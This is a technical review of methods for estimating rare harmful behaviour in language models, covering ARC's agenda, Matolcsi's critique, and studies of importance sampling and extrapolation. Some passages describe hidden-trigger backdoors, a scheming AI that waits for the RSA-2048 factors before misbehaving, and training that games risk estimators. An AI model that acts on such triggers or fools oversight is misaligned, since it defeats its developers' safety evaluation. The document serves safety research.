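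Latent adversarial training, an existing method, also avoids searching for inputs. It looks for small changes to a model's activations that produce the bad output, and trains the model to resist them. The Alignment Research Center compares this to sampling from the ordinary activations with Gaussian noise added. In the toy model, changing the gate's output would reveal the dangerous behaviour even if no detail were correct. The same change would also produce that behaviour in the disarmed model, because the method doesn't test whether any input could cause the change.

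However, training lowers the estimate, and a biased estimate can fall while the risk stays the same. Suppose an earlier layer replaces c with a number that equals 40 when every check succeeds and 20 otherwise. Every ordinary sample now gives 20, so the measured variance and the Gaussian estimate both fall to zero, even though the trigger is as likely as before.

Xu's layer-by-layer calculation might catch this change, because the calculation would have to pass through the step that detects 40 successful checks. But its estimate would be too low if the gate also required two copies of a 40-bit hash to agree. The copies always agree, so the true probability would stay at 2⁻⁴⁰, while the estimate would fall to 2⁻⁸⁰. It's unclear how often gradient descent would find loopholes like these, but the training signal would reward them, as it rewards any change that lowers the estimate.

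Adversarial training has a similar problem, because an importance sampling estimate could fall to zero while the model still responds to triggers with flat gradients.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that ARC's plan therefore calls for an "adversarially robust estimator", which stays accurate while training pushes against it. The researcher also notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could feasibly read the gate's threshold from them. This is one reason ARC wants to build its explanations during training.

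### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

The most detailed published criticism comes from David Matolcsi (2025), a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in his post *Low Probability Estimation*. He calls the 2024 experiments a negative result for ARC's methods. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

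One of his objections is that the properties that trigger a behavior may not be independent. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the three frequencies gives the rate of such prompts only if the properties are independent. That depends on what people write, and analyzing the network's weights may not reveal it.

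ARC usually replies that an estimator needs no more information about such things than the model has. The correlation should be somewhere in the weights if the model has learned it, and otherwise the model can't exploit it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but he points out that accepting it means giving up on forecasting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model usually has no information about how often prompts will trigger it.

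The more recent Alignment Research Center account instead proposes learning facts about the world from samples and reserving mechanistic analysis for the model, because training may have shaped the model's parameters to fool us and nothing has shaped the world that way. This seems right about deception, and it would work for correlations that are common enough to measure. But if a sample contains only two examples of each property, we can't learn much from it about how often all three coincide.

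Matolcsi is more sympathetic to using the estimate only as a quantity to minimise in training. He thinks experiments with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind could be fairly useful. But someone would still have to design distributions in which every sample looks realistic and at least a few trigger misbehaviour, without being able to identify any input that does.

Some triggers would defeat even that. In an old example of Paul Christiano's, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. The AI could confirm that the signal was real by multiplying the factors. A tester who fills in random numbers of the right size would hit a correct factor with probability around 10⁻³⁰⁸. Even a perfect estimator would report a risk that small, which Matolcsi says would be "lost in the noise" of training. If the model also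 had an accidental failure with probability 10⁻³⁰, removing the RSA trigger would change the total failure probability by about one part in 10²⁷⁸.

Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this problem and expects to need more sophisticated versions of the method, though he knows of no proposed solution. Hilton has since suggested that a tester could define a distribution by a condition, such as "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", without being able to sample from it. Here the condition would be "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048", which gives the trigger probability 1. An estimator that could work with such a definition would find the trigger, but only if the tester had thought to use RSA-2048 in the condition.

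His greatest doubt is whether good estimates are possible. He asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story can reach that ending in so many ways that he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what is on the web.

ARC again replies that it only needs to match what the model knows. Matolcsi says that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what this means for such a question. One clear meaning is the probability that a scheming model assigns to seeing its signal. But getting that number from an unwilling model is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and he doesn't see how passing distributions through the model's layers would help.

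Xu's post explains the reasoning behind ARC's reply. He grants that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, since even counting the solutions of a logic formula is too hard. But he argues that because training produced the dangerous behaviour, the relevant information must have been available to a process using no more computation than training. An estimator built alongside the model might collect the same information by starting from the assumption that the weights are random and revising it during training. Even if this argument shows that the information exists, it leaves open whether anyone can put it in a usable form.

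In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has come back as executive director, says that betting an explanation is not much harder to find than the behaviour is separate from, and riskier than, betting that explanations exist. He puts the chance that this riskier bet is right at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

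## Importance sampling and extrapolation in full-size language models

Wu and Hilton drew random inputs and made the model's output deterministic. Chat models write long answers and usually sample each token at random, so most work since 2024 instead fixes a prompt and estimates how often sampling leads to a rare output.

### Random inputs and random outputs

Two models could each give one harmful answer per million conversations in different ways. The first always answers harmfully to one prompt in a million and never to the others. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of answering any prompt harmfully. The 2024 setup would give the first model a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the second a probability of zero, because the second model's most likely answer is always harmless. Sampling many outputs from one ordinary prompt would give zero for the first model and about 10⁻⁶ for the second.

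For a fixed prompt c, the new quantity is

Pr[ h(y) = 1 ], with y drawn from p(y | c),

where y is a whole answer and h is a judge, often another language model, that returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour.

Importance sampling no longer needs independent tokens, as it did in ITGIS, because the model gives the probability of each output token given the preceding text. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of the answer given the prompt. But sampling answers to one prompt doesn't show how the model behaves on others. If a prompt gets one of the 40 details in the earlier hidden-trigger example wrong, the trigger won't fire, however many answers we sample.

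In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) kept the random inputs. Their method uses the embedding table of a small separate model to turn a random vector into a 40-token prompt, then applies a form of multilevel splitting whose levels are degrees of severity, such as the length of the answer. They estimated how often answers run past 20,000 tokens or fall into repetition on ten open-weight models, which always output their most likely token. They also tested two commercial models with the providers' usual random sampling. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they used 3,700 runs to estimate a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for an answer of at least 6,000 tokens. Naive sampling would take about 43,000 runs to produce ten such answers on average.

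The estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases Eshra and colleagues checked, none of which was extremely rare. Building the prompts from a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, so the estimates depend on the source of the strange prompts as well as on the model being tested.

### Sampling from an altered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first put 313 harmful requests repeatedly to five safety-trained models, without jailbreaks. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer.

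| Model | One answer, likeliest tokens | At least one of 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing 10,000 samples per request, the researchers sample answers from a copy of the model whose activations are shifted during generation so that it shows the behaviour more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

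As in ITGIS, the weight has one factor per token, so small differences compound. If the original model gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability 5 per cent lower than the copy does, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If every probability is 5 per cent higher, the weight is about 17,000. An estimate from such weights can depend almost entirely on one or two answers.

Angell and colleagues limit the weights in two ways. The altered copy can write just the opening and leave the rest to the original model, so the later factors are exactly 1. Within the opening, each token can come from a blend of the two models. If the original model's share of the blend is α, no factor can exceed 1/α. With a share of one half and an opening of ten tokens, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They chose the length of the opening, the blend and the strength of the alteration automatically, using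 a tenth of the requests.

The resulting estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For a probability around 10⁻⁴, 500 samples were enough, though 500 ordinary samples would contain a harmful answer only about one time in 20. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination in two of the models, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where the behaviour was rarest.

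These checks stop at about 10⁻⁴, the smallest nonzero rate that 10,000 samples can measure. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference rate was zero, which distorts the comparison near that limit. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer in the reference run. If it does, its reference rate is at least ten times too high.

Some of the estimates are far too small for the researchers to check, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for a request to Phi-4. An estimate that small may mean that the behaviour is very rare, or that the altered copy produces it in wordings the original model would almost never use and misses more likely ones.

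Another model also reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without adversarial intent. For Llama-3.1-8B, one rewording raised the estimate from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates readily produce harmful answers, but the low estimates for the original wordings remain unconfirmed. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be far off for another prompt with the same meaning.

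### Finding the altered model with gradients

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights instead of its activations. The method repeatedly samples from the current altered model and updates its weights by gradient descent. Each update aims to increase a signal that should make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. After training, the method uses fresh samples from the altered model to compute an ordinary importance sampling estimate.

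The penalty is needed because producing the event often is only half the task. Let r be the fraction of the altered model's outputs that show the event, μ the true probability and N the number of samples. The variance of the estimate is

(μ²/N) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ].

The first term shrinks as the event becomes more common. The χ² in the second term measures how much the altered model changes the relative frequencies of the different ways the event happens, and is zero if it leaves them unchanged.

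Suppose an event happens in two equally likely ways, and half of the altered model's outputs show it. If those outputs are split evenly between the two ways, 128 samples give a typical error of about 9 per cent. If 99 per cent of them show the same way, χ² is about 24 and the typical error rises to about 62 per cent. More than half of all runs would then contain no examples of the second way, like the earlier sampler that found only one of two causes.

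Yang and colleagues adjust the penalty during training based on how unequal the weights are. They acknowledge that this check can't detect when the altered model misses a class of outputs.

The tests covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. In most tests, the event was a chosen token appearing anywhere in an output of up to 50 tokens. For such events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 per cent of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ fell within about a factor of 16 of the true probability, on average across events.

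Yang and colleagues have much better reference values than Angell and colleagues. For each ordinary output, they add up the probability that the model gave the target token at every step until the token appears, rather than counting occurrences. If that probability is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 positions, every output contributes 10⁻⁹, even though almost none contains the token. The average of these sums is unbiased, and its standard error was around 1 per cent for the rarest events.

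A simpler estimator exists for the events that allow a precise check. It uses the token probabilities of ordinary outputs and needs no altered model. It doesn't work for an event such as "the agent deleted important data", for which one would have to design a signal. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. A signal that also covers harmless outputs wastes some samples, but one that misses a common way for the event to happen produces underestimates that the penalty can't correct.

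### Tilted completions

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, do without an altered model. They give each completion y a score φ(y) and sample from

p_λ(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−λφ(y)),

where λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. This is the same kind of tilt that MHIS applies to inputs. Where MHIS replaces one token at a time, their random walk cuts the current completion at a random point, writes a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result.

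MHIS has to estimate its normalising constant at a single temperature, whereas Dorman and colleagues run walks at several values of λ and solve for all the constants together. Walks with a mild tilt can then supply the ordinary completions, and walks with a strong tilt can supply the rare ones.

Their test model, TinyStories-8M, writes children's stories and has about 8 million parameters, fewer than the 2024 transformers. They estimated how often it writes text that is very hard to read or completions with unusually high or low probability. They compared the results only with direct sampling, the one method they considered comparable, so the estimates for the rarest outputs have no independent check.

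Cutting and rewriting completions works best when a completion can approach the event gradually. Yang and colleagues report that this method found no instances of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They were testing it as a competitor to their own method, but its failure resembles that of MHIS when the MHIS walks can't move between separate causes.

Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, improve such estimates after sampling. At each step they average over every possible next token, using probabilities the model has already computed, instead of using only the token drawn. The method needs a function that predicts the final result from the text so far. A perfect predictor would remove all the variance, but building one would require already knowing the answer. With a function learned from samples,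 they reduced the variance of Dorman and colleagues' estimator by a median of 12 per cent, which they equate to about 900,000 extra completions.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat both the prompt and the output as random. Each prompt has its own probability of producing the behaviour, and most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts where that probability is highest. They measure the probabilities on a small set of prompts and use them to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

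They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, says that the upper tail of many distributions approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which the fraction S(ψ) of prompts scoring above ψ satisfies

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

for high enough scores. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Setting S to 1/n and converting back to probabilities gives

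−ln p_n = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a),

where p_n is the forecast for the most dangerous of n prompts. Since a is negative, the right-hand side falls as n grows, and p_n rises.

Suppose the fitted line halves −ln p_n with each tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | −ln p_n | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.0000001 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

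A developer who samples one answer to each of 1,000 test prompts would probably see no failure. According to the forecast, though, a set of 100,000 prompts is likely to contain one that fails about one time in seven.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If both figures for their method cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Their method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the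 normal-distribution method.

In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one particular sentence, because the model can compute that sentence's probability in a single pass. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. The tails in that test were often, but not always, close to straight lines. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to measure the behaviour's probability on each prompt with less compute, and Angell and colleagues offer their estimator for this purpose.

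The fit depends on ten points, so an unusual sample of prompts can change its slope. It can also miss kinds of prompt that are absent from the sample. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a trick that always works. A test set of 1,000 has a 2 per cent chance of including such a prompt, and the other prompts' scores would not reveal it, but a set of 100,000 would contain about two. The method also assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, and adversaries have a strong incentive to use different ones. The tests covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, much less than the gap between a test set and billions of daily messages.

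### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri, in the 2026 forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate from one model to another. They start with Qwen 3 4B and a modified version that rarely refuses requests, and combine the two models' logits at every token:

α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (modified logits).

The mixture is the original model at α = 1 and the modified one at α = 0. They measure how often it complies with a harmful request, at values of α where it does so often enough to be counted. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, using only rates below 50 per cent, and read off the line's value at α = 1.

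The straight line has been observed in these models but not proven. A simple case shows why it might hold. If the model made one choice between complying and refusing, the log odds of complying would be exactly linear in α, because the logits are. For small probabilities, the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so the log of the rate would also be nearly linear.

The approximation is worse near 50 per cent. Suppose the odds of complying fall from 100:1 in the modified model to 1:1,000,000 in the original. A line fitted to the rates between 28 per cent and 1 per cent, at steps of 0.05 in α, predicts a rate of 2.3 in a million, slightly more than double the true rate. Noise near the limit of detection also raises the estimate. At a true rate of 0.5 per cent, 100 samples contain at least one compliant answer 39 per cent of the time, and the measured rate is then at least 1 per cent.

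Underestimates can be much larger. The original model might also comply for a reason that has nothing to do with refusal, such as misreading the request. If that happens once in 10,000 answers at every α, it hardly affects the measured rates, so the line would still predict about two in a million when the true rate is about 100 in a million.

### Access to the network and knowledge of the behaviour

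| Method | Access to the network | Knowledge of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | activations and token probabilities | examples of it |
| Yang and colleagues | weights, gradients and token probabilities | a differentiable signal that leads towards it |
| Dorman and colleagues | continuations of partly written outputs | a graded score |
| Eshra and colleagues | complete outputs | a graded score |
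| Jones and colleagues | token probabilities, or many outputs per prompt | a representative set of prompts |
| Pernice and Aranguri | logits of two related models | a second model in which it is common |

In the 2024 comparison, the extrapolation method QLD fitted activations. Here, the two extrapolation methods work from the model's outputs (token probabilities or logits), while two of the importance samplers alter the network's internals. None of the six methods reaches the higher grades of structural knowledge described earlier, which involve calculating through the layers or explaining how the network produces the behaviour.

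These methods rely more on knowledge of the behaviour. Angell's and Pernice's methods work only if the behaviour has already appeared somewhere. A developer could write a graded score or a differentiable signal for a failure nobody has seen, but it would help only if the model showed partial progress towards that failure.

### A direct comparison on one task

Of these studies, only Pernice and Aranguri's compares extrapolation with importance sampling on the same task. They took harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B refused 100 times out of 100 and asked which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. Both methods used the same modified model, so their information about the network was closer to equal than in the 2024 comparison.

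Extrapolation beat importance sampling and matched the accuracy of naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples. But the importance sampler drew whole answers from the modified model, without the blending, switching or tuning that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights. Differences between the original and modified models would therefore have compounded fully in its weights over a long answer.

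The scoring also favoured extrapolation. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method gives a higher estimate to a request the model sometimes complied with than to one it never complied with. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave the score unchanged, so an unbiased estimator has no advantage over one with a consistent bias. Chance also affects which group a request falls in, since a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has a 37 per cent chance of producing no compliant answer. A fairer test would use a tuned importance sampler and measure how far each method's estimates are from known probabilities.
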